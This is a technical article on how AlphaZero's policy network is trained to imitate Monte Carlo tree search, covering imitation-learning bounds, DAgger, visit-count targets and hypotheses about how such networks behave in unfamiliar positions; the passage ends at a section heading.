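# Training a fast network to imitate tree search, and how it behaves in unfamiliar situations

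## How tree search trains a fast network, and what might go wrong

DeepMind introduced the game-playing program AlphaZero in 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and it beat a world-champion program in each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (learning from the results of one's own actions), credits it as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

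The design combines two ways of choosing a move. A tree search explores possible continuations from the current position and evaluates where they lead. A neural network is much faster because it takes in the position and gives a probability for every move in a single pass. The network guides the search, and training then adjusts the network until its output resembles the search's result.

After training, the network can choose moves without the search, and it is then called the raw network. How it behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on is an open question. A search can test a natural-looking move and find that it loses. A network that has learned to reproduce the search's answers may or may not have acquired a similar ability, and it may also have copied some wrong answers from the search.

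### The network and the search

AlphaZero descends from a Go program, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Its neural network is a function f with adjustable parameters θ. It takes a board position s and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

The first, p, is a list of probabilities, where p(a) is the probability of move a. The second, v, is a number that estimates how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 for a sure loss to +1 for a sure win. The parts that produce p and v are called the policy network and the value network. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had two separate networks, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have one network with two outputs.

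The search is a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree whose root is the current position, whose branches are moves and whose other nodes are the positions those moves lead to. For each move a from a position s, the program stores three numbers. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, Q(s, a) is the average value it has found beyond the move, and P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network initially gave the move. The search runs hundreds of simulations, each a single walk down the tree in four steps.

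In the selection step, the simulation starts at the root and takes whichever move has the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a). It does the same at the next position, and goes on until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree. The term U is a bonus for exploration:

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s) is the total number of tries of all moves from s, and the constant c sets how strongly the search explores. This rule is a variant of PUCT. A move with a high prior and few tries gets a large bonus. Each further try of that move increases the denominator and shrinks the bonus, so in a long search the choice eventually depends mainly on the measured average Q.

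Expansion adds the new position to the tree. The program then evaluates the position by running the network on it once, which gives the priors of its moves (p) and an estimate of its worth (v). Older MCTS programs got this estimate from a rollout, which plays the game to its end quickly and roughly, but AlphaGo Zero doesn't use rollouts. Backup then carries the estimate along the path back to the root. For every move on the path, the program adds one to N and sets Q to the average of all evaluations that simulations have brought back through that move, with the sign reversed wherever the other player is to move. If a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the true score instead of the network's estimate.

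AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move. When they are finished, the search turns the visit counts at the root into a probability for each move:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

The sum is over all moves b from the root, and the parameter τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most visited move.

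### Three moves, one hundred simulations

Suppose a position offers three moves, A, B and C, and the policy network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Let c be 1. (The position is invented, but the arithmetic follows the rule above.)

If the first simulation goes to A and the value network rates the resulting position at +0.3, A then scores 0.3 + 0.6 × √1 / 2 = 0.60. An untried move starts with a Q of zero, so B scores 0.30 and C scores 0.10. The second simulation therefore follows A again, goes one move deeper, and reaches a strong reply by the opponent, worth −0.5 to the player at the root. A's average falls to −0.10 and its score to −0.10 + 0.6 × √2 / 3, or about 0.18. B now scores 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, so it gets the third simulation.

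After 100 simulations the record at the root might look like this:

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus U | Target at τ = 1 | Target at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 23 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.30 | 74 | +0.11 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.10 | 3 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Q and U add up to 0.15 for all three moves. PUCT typically evens out these scores because it always visits the move with the highest score next, and the visit lowers that score. A better move needs many visits before its score falls to the level of the others, so the visit counts indicate which move is better.

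The network gave A twice as much weight as B, but the search reversed that order. The network must now learn to produce the numbers in the target column.

### What the network learns from

Training adjusts θ by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly nudges the parameters in whatever direction reduces a measure of error, the loss. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero, used the same loss as AlphaGo Zero:

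l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game for the player to move, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The first term penalises the value network when its prediction differs from z. The second term, a cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. The third term adds up the squares of all the parameters and multiplies the sum by a small constant λ, to discourage the network from fitting its training examples too closely.

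In the example, the cross-entropy is 1.08 for the network's original probabilities. Its minimum is 0.67, which it reaches when p equals π. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the value term adds 0.64.

This calculation doesn't include the opponent's strong reply to A. The search found the reply, which affected the visit counts, but the program discards the whole branch below A once it plays B. The network gets three probabilities and a game result. Gradient descent could use these to train the network to detect such replies, or it could just train it to play B on boards that look like this one. The two outcomes may be impossible to tell apart on the training positions. They behave differently only when a board looks like this one but lacks the strong reply, or has the reply but looks different.

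The updated network then guides the next round of searches, and their results train it again. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. A new version of the network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped that check and continually updated a single network. It used 800 simulations per move, and in chess it played 44 million games in nine hours.

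The search chose the moves for both sides in all of these games, which affects the positions the network is trained on. To broaden their range, AlphaGo Zero picked the first 30 moves of each game at τ = 1, so that less-visited moves were also played, and mixed random noise into the priors at the root with a weight of 25%. Positions that neither side would normally allow are still rare. The results z come from the same games, so the value network estimates how a position turns out when both players keep searching, not when the raw network plays on without search.

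Silver and colleagues called the search a "policy improvement operator" because its probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the raw p. This is an empirical pattern, and it has exceptions. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, a 2022 conference paper, points out that AlphaZero's way of adding noise at the root does not guarantee an improvement. The noise can steer some of the simulations to poor moves, and the visit counts then include those simulations. The paper proposes a different way of sampling moves that does guarantee an improvement, but only if the search evaluates the moves correctly. The network can therefore be trained on a target that is worse than the prior it replaces.

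### Amplification and distillation

A second group, Anthony, Tian and Barber, published the same loop in 2017 under the name Expert Iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They described the tree search as an expert and the network as its apprentice. The network learns to imitate the search, the improved network then guides the search, and the stronger search produces new examples for the network to imitate. They compared this to human study, in which deliberate analysis sharpens intuition and better intuition improves analysis.

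Their game was Hex, on a board of 9 × 9 cells, where each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. Before using the network to improve the search, they tested the imitation step alone, with a fixed MCTS of 10,000 simulations per move as the expert. One network learned only which move the search chose, while another learned the share of visits each move received, as in AlphaZero. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger (a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four). Visit shares show which decisions are close, so training penalizes the network only slightly for confusing two moves of similar worth, and the network can be more accurate where the choice matters.

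They then let the apprentice play, collected 300,000 positions from its games in three batches, and ran the expert on each one to get its answer. This is the DAgger method of imitation learning, which trains the learner on situations that its own actions lead to. Training this way added another 120 Elo points. Without any search, the finished network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had been trained to imitate.

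That result shows that a network can match its teacher. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, on Atari video games, the network remained well below the search's level of play even with 800,000 examples. But the teacher in Hex was a plain search without any neural guidance, and it did not improve as the network trained. When Anthony and colleagues used the trained network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain version. In the full loop, the teacher keeps improving in this way and stays ahead of the network. The largest AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 Elo with search, while its raw network was rated 3,055.

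DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented it as a step towards algorithms that need no human knowledge, which for some problems is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. The next day Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), drew a different lesson in the post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Christiano described the search as a way of amplifying the network. The program calls the network, a weak decision-maker, many times and combines the answers into a better decision than any single call would give. The opposite step, distillation, trains the network to produce that decision directly. The amplified version improves as the network does, so the network "chases this moving target", as Christiano put it. Christiano's proposal for alignment, iterated distillation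 and amplification (IDA), repeats these two steps with a human directing the amplification.

A reader of the post observed that the loop works in Go because the search looks at actual future positions and each game eventually has a winner, which keeps the network's predictions from drifting completely away from reality. Other uses of amplification may have no such check. Even in Go, the check applies only to positions that games reach.

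### The 2022 exchange

The question about unfamiliar situations came up in August 2022, in the comments under Ivan Vendrov's post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. Vendrov argued that trained networks are unlikely to run searches internally, since searching uses computation that a network could put to better use. When pressed for an example of a capable system that does not search, Vendrov named AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, and said it very likely does not weigh many possibilities before it acts. The full AlphaZero differs from AlphaStar in this respect, since it clearly does consider many possibilities before choosing a move.

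AlphaZero's policy network by itself fitted neither description, and Vendrov admitted to being confused about it. Vendrov expected that the network does no searching, but wondered whether it might have "mis-generalization properties" similar to those of search, because it is "literally trained to imitate the outcome of a search". A system mis-generalises when it behaves well in training but systematically badly in situations that training did not cover (off-distribution). Elsewhere in the discussion, Vendrov had called search more brittle than other equally capable methods, and more likely to mis-generalise catastrophically.

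Vendrov offered this as an intuition, but a simple mechanism could explain it. A search compares many candidates and picks the one with the best evaluation. If the evaluations contain errors, the winner is more likely than the other candidates to be overrated. This effect grows with the number of candidates compared, and the errors are presumably larger off-distribution. A network trained to imitate the winners could learn to favour the same overrated moves, even though it doesn't compare candidates itself.

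A commenter in the thread *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?* added that if the network takes on the character of the process that trained it, the decision theory used for amplification (the rule for choosing an action given one's beliefs and goals) might matter. The commenter suggested that two decision theories could produce networks whose behaviour looks the same near the training distribution but differs far from it. The commenter was unsure that "robustness" was the right word for this, and expected every model to fail if taken far enough from familiar situations, so new models would have to be ready before anyone went that far.

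Another participant in the same thread wanted to define search by behaviour, so that a system counts as searching if it acts as if it were iterating over solutions, especially outside the training distribution. Under that definition, nobody can tell whether the policy network is searching just by watching it play ordinary games.

### Three hypotheses

Vendrov and the replier wrote only a few lines and ran no experiments, but their remarks suggest three testable hypotheses.

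Lost correction is the hypothesis that the search catches the network's errors and the raw network does not. It can be tested by giving the same unfamiliar positions to the raw network and to the same network with search. If the hypothesis holds for unfamiliar situations, the gap between the two should widen there. A gap alone is not enough, because AlphaGo Zero had one of more than 2,000 Elo points in ordinary games. Suppose the raw network errs in 10% of familiar positions and the search in 4%. Error rates of 40% and 8% in unfamiliar positions would support lost correction, while 14% and 8% would suggest that what the network learned carries over fairly well. Rates of 40% and 34% would also leave the gap unchanged, but because the search now corrects few of the network's errors.

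The search can miss a good move because it depends on the network it is meant to correct. For example, if a move has a prior of 0.001 in a search of 800 simulations with c = 1, its score while untried never rises above 0.001 × √800, or about 0.03. If another move keeps an average value higher than that, the search will never try the first move, however good it is.

Inherited failure is the hypothesis that a network trained on a search's answers repeats the search's mistakes. If so, the search and the raw network should at least make the same mistakes in the same positions. But a shared mistake could have started in either one, because the search uses the network's priors and value estimates, and the network is trained on targets from the search. Changing the teacher would provide better evidence. Inheritance is the likelier explanation if a network of the same architecture, trained on something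 else, lacks the mistake, or if altering the search alters the mistake in the network trained on it.

Some evidence suggests that a network's move choices in familiar positions reflect what it was trained on. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves correctly 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the network trained on the search, but it lost to the self-taught program. Neither figure shows how the networks behave in unfamiliar positions. The search may also have passed on errors about ladders, which are forced capturing sequences in Go that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training. A search that stops before the end of a ladder can misjudge it and train the network to make the same mistake, though the paper does not establish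 that this caused the delay.

Training on game results makes the network less likely to inherit the search's mistakes, because a mistake that loses games affects the result, z. In self-play, however, both players run the same program. If neither side can exploit a mistake, it doesn't lose games, and training has no signal to correct it. Inherited mistakes should therefore be most common where an outside opponent would play in a way that the program never does.

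The same network can show both lost correction and inherited failure, because they concern different errors. Suppose a raw network fails in 40 of 100 unfamiliar positions, and turning the search back on fixes 25 of the failures. Those 25 are due to lost correction. The other 15 may be inherited, and they need a different remedy.

The third hypothesis is that off-distribution behaviour depends on the amplifying decision procedure, the rule that turns many evaluations into one decision. Chess programs before AlphaZero mostly used minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best move and so values a move by the opponent's best reply. AlphaZero instead averages the evaluations in the tree below a move. Silver and colleagues explained in the AlphaZero paper that averaging lets the network's errors cancel out, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to the root.

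Suppose a move allows ten replies, of which nine leave the player at +0.3 and one at −0.9. Minimax values the move at −0.9 and a plain average values it at +0.18, so the network learns from a different target depending on which is used. If the −0.9 is accurate, minimax correctly accounts for a refutation that the average understates. If it is an error by the value network, minimax rejects a good move. In MCTS the difference shrinks as the search grows, because PUCT sends more and more visits to the opponent's strong replies.

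One could test this hypothesis by training two networks from the same starting point with different procedures, keeping everything else equal, and checking that they play alike in familiar positions. If they differ in unfamiliar positions by more than two runs of the same procedure do, the procedure matters in the way the 2022 reply proposed. Otherwise, the result is evidence against the hypothesis.

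## What theory says about imitating a search

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert. The theory is older than AlphaZero, and the experts have mostly been people, such as drivers and helicopter pilots. The same mathematics applies when the policy network copies a tree search.

### How small errors lead to unfamiliar positions

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the expert's decisions and trains the learner to predict them. AlphaZero's training is close to this, since the search plays both sides of every game and the network learns to predict its choices. When the network later plays without the search, it sometimes picks a move the search would have avoided. This leads to a kind of position it has seen less often, so it is more likely to err again. The mismatch between the situations a learner trained on and the ones it meets is called covariate shift.

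Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Let T be the number of decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. If the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert visits, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

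Roughly, the learner makes its first mistake at any given step with probability at most ε, and in the worst case it then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step. There are at most T steps, each with a risk of at most ε and a loss of up to T. The bound assumes this worst case because ε measures the learner's error rate only in situations the expert encounters, and after a mistake the learner may never return to one.

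Suppose the network makes 200 moves in a game and has an error rate of 1%. If its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of making at least one. The bound is 200² × 0.01 = 400, which is uninformative here because the network can make at most 200 mistakes. An example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite, gives an exact average for a bad case. A learner predicts each symbol of a two-symbol sequence from the symbol before, so one slip makes all its later predictions wrong until a second slip corrects them. Over 200 predictions, with a 1% chance of a slip at each, it makes about 76 mistakes on average.

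| Error rate ε | Cloning bound, T²ε | Average in Kääriäinen's example | Linear bound, Tε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | 76 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 40 | 18 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 2 | 0.02 |

The two bounds are upper limits, and a real network may do far better. In chess, for example, many positions that follow a slightly inferior move are still ordinary.

### Asking the expert about the learner's positions

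The last column of the table belongs to DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues introduced and that Anthony and colleagues later used in Hex. After a first round on the expert's own decisions, each further round adds the expert's answers in the situations that the learner has just reached, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. The bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in situations the learner reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and the bound in the example above is 2 mistakes.

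DAgger reaches this bound, up to an added constant, only under strong assumptions. Some policy that the learner can represent must have a low error across all the situations collected. The training method must also be "no-regret", meaning its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues rely on a strongly convex loss for this, but a deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters. The number of rounds needed grows roughly with uT if each round has unlimited data. With a few games per round, their basic analysis requires on the order of u²T² rounds, or 40,000 in the example. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cautions that the bound depends on the loss achievable in the situations visited and does not guarantee performance with finite data.

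Suppose the only cost in chess is 1 for losing the game. A single blunder can turn a won position into a lost one even if the search plays every later move, so u is 1 and uTε is again 2, which is too large to limit the probability of losing. The cloning bound also shrinks to Tε, because the total cost of a game is at most 1. DAgger can therefore guarantee that the network rarely disagrees with the search, but a rare disagreement may still lose the game.

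Ross and colleagues ran one experiment in Super Mario Bros. with a planner as the expert, which makes it a small model of the AlphaZero case. The planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of its actions, while the learner, a set of linear classifiers, received only features of the screen. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the cloned controller had no training examples of being right next to one. It sometimes ended up there and got stuck, and more recordings of the planner did not help. Under DAgger, the controller got stuck during training, the planner labelled those situations, and the controller learned to get out. It covered about 3,000 units of stages that were around 4,250 units long.

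This is a simple example of lost correction, because the imitator lacked the planner's ability to escape. A deep network might have learned to escape by generalizing from similar situations, which linear classifiers are poorly suited to do.

### A correction from 2024

For years the quadratic bound was the usual argument against behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the growth with T² comes partly from the choice of loss. Counting wrong actions treats each decision separately. The logarithmic loss, summed over an episode, measures the probability the learner assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so a low loss constrains the learner's behaviour over entire episodes. With n expert episodes, total rewards between 0 and R, and a finite set Π of candidate policies, the learner's shortfall is at most on the order of R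 log|Π| / n, a bound that does not explicitly include episode length.

This result requires a deterministic expert, a learner that uses the same parameters at every step, and a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's. If the total reward over an episode can reach T, the bound grows linearly with T, as DAgger's does in favourable cases. Foster and colleagues also proved that DAgger-style methods cannot improve on this bound without further assumptions about the policies. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the learner and the expert did not widen as episodes got longer.

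AlphaZero meets some of these conditions, since its policy loss is logarithmic and one network handles every position. But the search runs the network 800 times per move, and there is little reason to think that a single pass can represent the search's result exactly. The gap of more than 2,000 Elo between AlphaGo Zero and its raw network suggests that a single pass could not. The theorem also concerns average performance in the environment that produced the data, and an opponent who steers the game toward positions unlike those in the data changes that environment.

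Board games are among the easier cases. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that compounding errors look milder when actions are discrete, as they are in board games. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, these errors can grow exponentially, and other researchers have proved that no change to the learning procedure alone can prevent this.

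### Refutations that never reach the training data

Covariate shift would affect an imitator of any expert, but a search creates a more specific gap because the program discards the branches it rejects, as it did with move A in the earlier example. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), which reports on an AlphaZero-style program trained on a single eight-GPU machine, gives the typical chess case of a move that wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. Once the search prefers a safer move, the training data has no example of the position after the capture.

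If an opponent later takes such a pawn, the raw network has to find the dangerous reply without having trained on positions like this, because nobody took the pawn in its training games. The value network wasn't trained on these positions either. This also affects the search, which relies on the value network's estimates of them to reject the capture next time.

How much this matters depends on how much the rejected positions differ from those that appear in games. A knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) after a greedy capture may look like forks in other games, so the network could recognise it. The data contains fewer positions like those that arise only after a move no competent program would make.

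AlphaZero also plays badly at first, so its early games contain many blunders and the replies that punish them. But newer games replace these in the training data. In the setup of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the buffer held only the latest million positions, with at most about 30 from each game. The network then trains for a long time on better games, and it could lose what it learned from the early blunders.

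To explore, AlphaZero picks each move in the first 30 plies (15 moves by each player) with probability proportional to its visits, so it sometimes plays refuted moves. In the earlier example, the refuted move A had 23% of the visits, so the program would play it in nearly a quarter of the games that reached that position within those 30 plies. It would play a move with one visit out of 800 in about one such game in 800. After ply 30, the program always plays the most visited move. The noise that AlphaZero adds to the priors has little effect on this, because it makes the search look at unusual moves, but the program still plays one only if it gets the most visits.

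*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) confirmed that this limits what AlphaZero sees deep in the game. Its alternative, Go-Exploit, starts many games from an archive of earlier positions. One version archives positions that occurred in games, and another uses positions from inside the search trees, which can include the rejected lines. If missing refutations badly weakened the network, the second version should have done better. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two versions gave similar results in Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go. That counts somewhat against the missing-refutation argument, though the tests measured playing strength, not behaviour in unusual positions.

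Tsai and colleagues thought that the choice of restart positions mattered more. They defined a position's regret as the squared difference between the search's evaluation and the final result, averaged from that position to the end of the game. They trained an additional part of the network to rank positions by regret, including positions that appeared only in search trees, and restarted games from those ranked highest. Across 9 × 9 Go, 10 × 10 Othello and 11 × 11 Hex, this method beat AlphaZero by an average of 77 Elo and Go-Exploit by 89, so Go-Exploit's random restarts did not help in these games. When they used their method to continue training a strong 9 × 9 Go network, its win rate against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. Neither of the other methods improved it.

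Braun's program uses both kinds of variety. About half of its games begin after up to eight random legal plies, and the rest restart from archived positions and take a different branch from the original game. The archive favours positions where the search found several plausible moves, so the new branches are mostly close alternatives. Clear blunders enter the games mainly through the random openings. The missing-refutation argument is therefore weak for openings and for moves that were nearly good enough to play, and strongest for clear blunders in the middlegame and endgame.

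### Why a perfect fit settles nothing elsewhere

Even a network that matched the search exactly in every training position could do anything in other positions. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models*. A diffusion language model writes text by filling in a sequence of blanks over several steps. It trains on real text with some of the symbols blanked out.

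The proof uses a language with two symbols, a and b, and only two valid texts of length n, one all a's and the other all b's. Training blanks out either every symbol or about half of them at random. In a partly blanked text, all the visible symbols are the same, and a student with zero loss fills the blanks with that symbol. If everything is blank, it gives a and b equal probability at each position. A text that shows both an a and a b never occurs in training, so the proof can leave the student's behaviour on such texts "arbitrary".

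The student then has to write a text itself. In its first step it fills about half of the blanks, choosing what goes in each by an independent coin toss. The probability that all the tosses agree is at most 2 × (3/4)ⁿ, which is about 0.6% for n = 20. Otherwise the student has produced a mixed text, and its training does not determine how it should continue.

The proof applies only partly to AlphaZero. The mixed texts come from filling several positions in a text independently, whereas AlphaZero chooses one chess move at a time. Even a perfect teacher would produce mixed texts if it used the same procedure. But in both cases, training does not constrain what the student does with inputs outside the training data. One student with zero loss could complete a mixed text with whichever symbol is more common and another could always write b, and no amount of data from valid texts would distinguish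 them. Likewise, two policy networks could agree with the search in every training position and differ completely after a blunder.

How a real network behaves outside its training data depends on its architecture and on gradient descent, which make some ways of extending a pattern more likely than others. The extension is often sensible, but the loss doesn't measure these tendencies, and only experiments can show what they are.

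### What the visit counts contain

The policy network's target is the search's visit shares, and these have a more exact meaning than their origin in a hand-made rule suggests. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that they approximate the solution of an optimisation problem:

maximise over y: Σ q(a) y(a) − λ KL(p, y)

Here y is a list of move probabilities, q(a) is the value the search measured for move a, and p is the network's prior. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y is from p. The first term favours moves with high values, and the second, called a regulariser, penalises departures from the prior. Its weight is λ = c√N / (k + N) for N simulations and k legal moves, so the prior matters less as the search gets longer. The solution is

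y(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a))

with α set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The example with moves A, B and C shows how close the approximation can be. With c = 1, N = 100 and k = 3, λ is 0.097. Setting α to 0.15 gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.73 and 0.04, close to the visit shares of 0.23, 0.74 and 0.03. The small differences arise because Grill and colleagues add one visit to every move. The scores Q + U evened out at the same α because the optimum requires equal scores. If the values stayed the same and the search ran 800 simulations, the probabilities would be about 0.10, 0.89 and 0.02.

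So the network learns a compromise between the values measured by the search and its own prior. Moves A and C had the same measured value, −0.10, but A's target is several times higher than C's, entirely because of the prior. A short search therefore returns some of the network's prior to it as if it were a search result, which is one way an error can persist through many rounds of training.

Fitting the visit shares by cross-entropy preserves the ranking of the moves and roughly how close the decision was. It discards the opponent's replies and the difference between a move the search refuted and one it hardly looked at, since both get few visits. It also discards the values the search measured, apart from their effect on the shares, although some programs use them elsewhere. Braun's program, for example, blends a little of the search's value into the value network's target.

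A small chance of blundering also adds little to the loss. If the search puts all its weight on one move and the network gives that move 95% and a losing move 5%, the loss is only 0.05 above its minimum. A network that picked its moves at random from such probabilities would have an 87% chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves. Always playing the most probable move avoids this, as long as the right move has the highest probability.

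Grill and colleagues argued that visit counts are a poor target when the search is short. After the search finds a promising move, it takes many more visits for the counts to reflect it, and a move that the search never tries gets no improved target. They tested replacing the counts with the exact solution in MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of the game. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the change helped greatly at 5 simulations per move, mainly because of the better training target. From about 24 simulations on, the two versions performed similarly.

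A longer search would also often give a different answer. In Braun's program, a search with 600 visits chose the same move as one with 10,000 visits in only 72.4% of positions. A network that copied the shorter search perfectly would disagree with the longer one in the same positions.

### Choosing the best of many noisy evaluations

A search favours overrated moves, and this bias grows with the number of moves it compares. Suppose several moves are equally good and the errors in their evaluations are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.56σ (σ/√π) when there are two moves and by 1.54σ when there are ten.

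If the moves are equally good, this does no harm to the choice itself. It does harm when a search compares a sound move with many bad ones that it can't evaluate accurately. Suppose the sound move is worth 0.2 and the search evaluates it exactly, while the alternatives are worth 0 and their evaluations have errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. With two such alternatives, at least one looks better than the sound move 17% of the time. With ten, this happens 62% of the time, so considering more candidates makes the decision worse even though each evaluation is as accurate as before.

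MCTS has some protection against this because its averaging lets independent errors partly cancel. Grill and colleagues also note that its value at the root tends to be slightly too low, because positions further down have been searched less. Neither effect helps when the value network's errors run in the same direction across a whole class of positions, which is most likely for positions unlike its training data.

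Self-play corrects overrated moves more readily than underrated ones. The program plays the moves it overrates, and the results can correct its estimates, but it leaves underrated moves unplayed, so those estimates may stay wrong for a long time. In familiar positions, a trained network therefore probably makes fewer overestimates than underestimates. In unfamiliar positions, self-play hasn't corrected the overestimates, and a search picks out the overrated moves.

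### Remedies with some theory behind them

Unlike a human expert, a search can label any position given some computing time, so anyone training a network to imitate a search can use the DAgger remedy. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) presents a version called DistIL, in which the teacher gives a full probability distribution over actions. The method was developed for language models, where the teacher is the same model with extra information such as an error log. The learner acts, the teacher gives its probabilities in each situation the learner reached, and training minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the learner's.

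They proved that the direction of the comparison matters. Some related methods minimise the reverse KL divergence, which averages the mismatch over the student's choices instead of the teacher's. In an invented example that follows the pattern of their proof, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student chooses them with probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, and the teacher with 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49, so the student's average reward is 0.40 and the teacher's is 0.505. A small idealised step on the reverse divergence mostly takes probability away from the middle action and gives much of it to the worthless one, so the student's reward falls. The same kind of step on the cross-entropy raises the student's reward in proportion to the gap between the two averages. AlphaZero already uses the cross-entropy, but it would have to change the source of its positions to resemble DistIL.

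DistIL also attributes later disagreements partly to earlier actions. In a two-step example, training settled on an average reward of 1/3 without this and reached 2/5 with it. The equivalent for a raw chess network would be learning to avoid positions where it can't imitate the search.

Another approach leaves the expert alone and changes the student. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the average of N separately distilled networks. Their theorem applies where the unfamiliar situations are symmetric versions of the familiar ones, such as rotations. Under strict assumptions, which include infinitely wide networks and a teacher that is optimal in the training situations, the student's shortfall in the new situations is at most a constant times

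κC₁ + C₂/√N

C₁ and C₂ are also constants. κ is the largest distance from any possible rotation to the nearest one in the training data. For points in a plane, κ is 0.77 with four evenly spaced rotations and 0.39 with eight. Varied data reduce the first term, and a larger ensemble reduces the second.

In a test with a simulated robot arm, all versions scored about 1.17 on the training tasks. On unseen rotations, a single network scored 0.39 after training on two rotations, 0.78 after four and 1.11 after eight. With four rotations, using 100 networks instead of one raised the score to 0.98. The advice also held in a maze-like grid world that breaks most of the assumptions, where an ensemble of ten networks distilled on varied situations did significantly better in new mazes than the agent it had learned from.

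The theorem allows the teacher to be arbitrarily bad outside the training situations, and its mistakes there don't affect the student, which is never trained on them. The student should therefore inherit failures mainly from mistakes the search makes in positions it labels. But the teacher in these experiments was an ordinary trained policy without a search. Symmetry also can't recover a missing refutation, because no rotation or reflection turns the position before a blunder into the position after it.

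Half of one dataset in the grid-world experiments came from a policy that explored without regard to reward. The added variety helped networks that learned the teacher's answers in those situations, but networks that copied the recorded actions did considerably worse, because half of the actions were aimless. Braun's program avoids this problem by training only on the searched positions that follow its random opening moves.

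All the methods that query the teacher in new states assume that its answers there are good. DistIL's guarantee requires a teacher that is better on average than the student. Sun and colleagues also train on the states the student reaches, but because these can be far from anything the teacher trained on, they give less weight to its answers where it is unsure. A tree search has the same weakness, because its answers depend on a value network that may be just as far from its own training data. Visit counts are a poor warning sign of this, since a search can put nearly all its visits on a move that its value network badly overrates.

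## Performance with the search switched off

Comparing a program like AlphaZero with its network playing without search indicates how much of the program's strength depends on the search. Most published comparisons come from ordinary games, where the positions resemble the training data.

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's raw network had an Elo rating of 3,055. This was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144. The full AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, and by the Elo formula the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against it.

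KataGo's estimated rating is about 2,738 with no search, 3,063 with 8 playouts per move (a playout is one simulation) and 4,500 with 512. DeepMind used a different scale, so only the differences are comparable. The first 8 playouts add 325 points, enough to win about 87% of games against the raw network. The next six doublings add about 240 points each. A large rating gap doesn't require a large difference in the quality of individual moves, since a rare blunder can lose a game.

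### A game small enough to check completely

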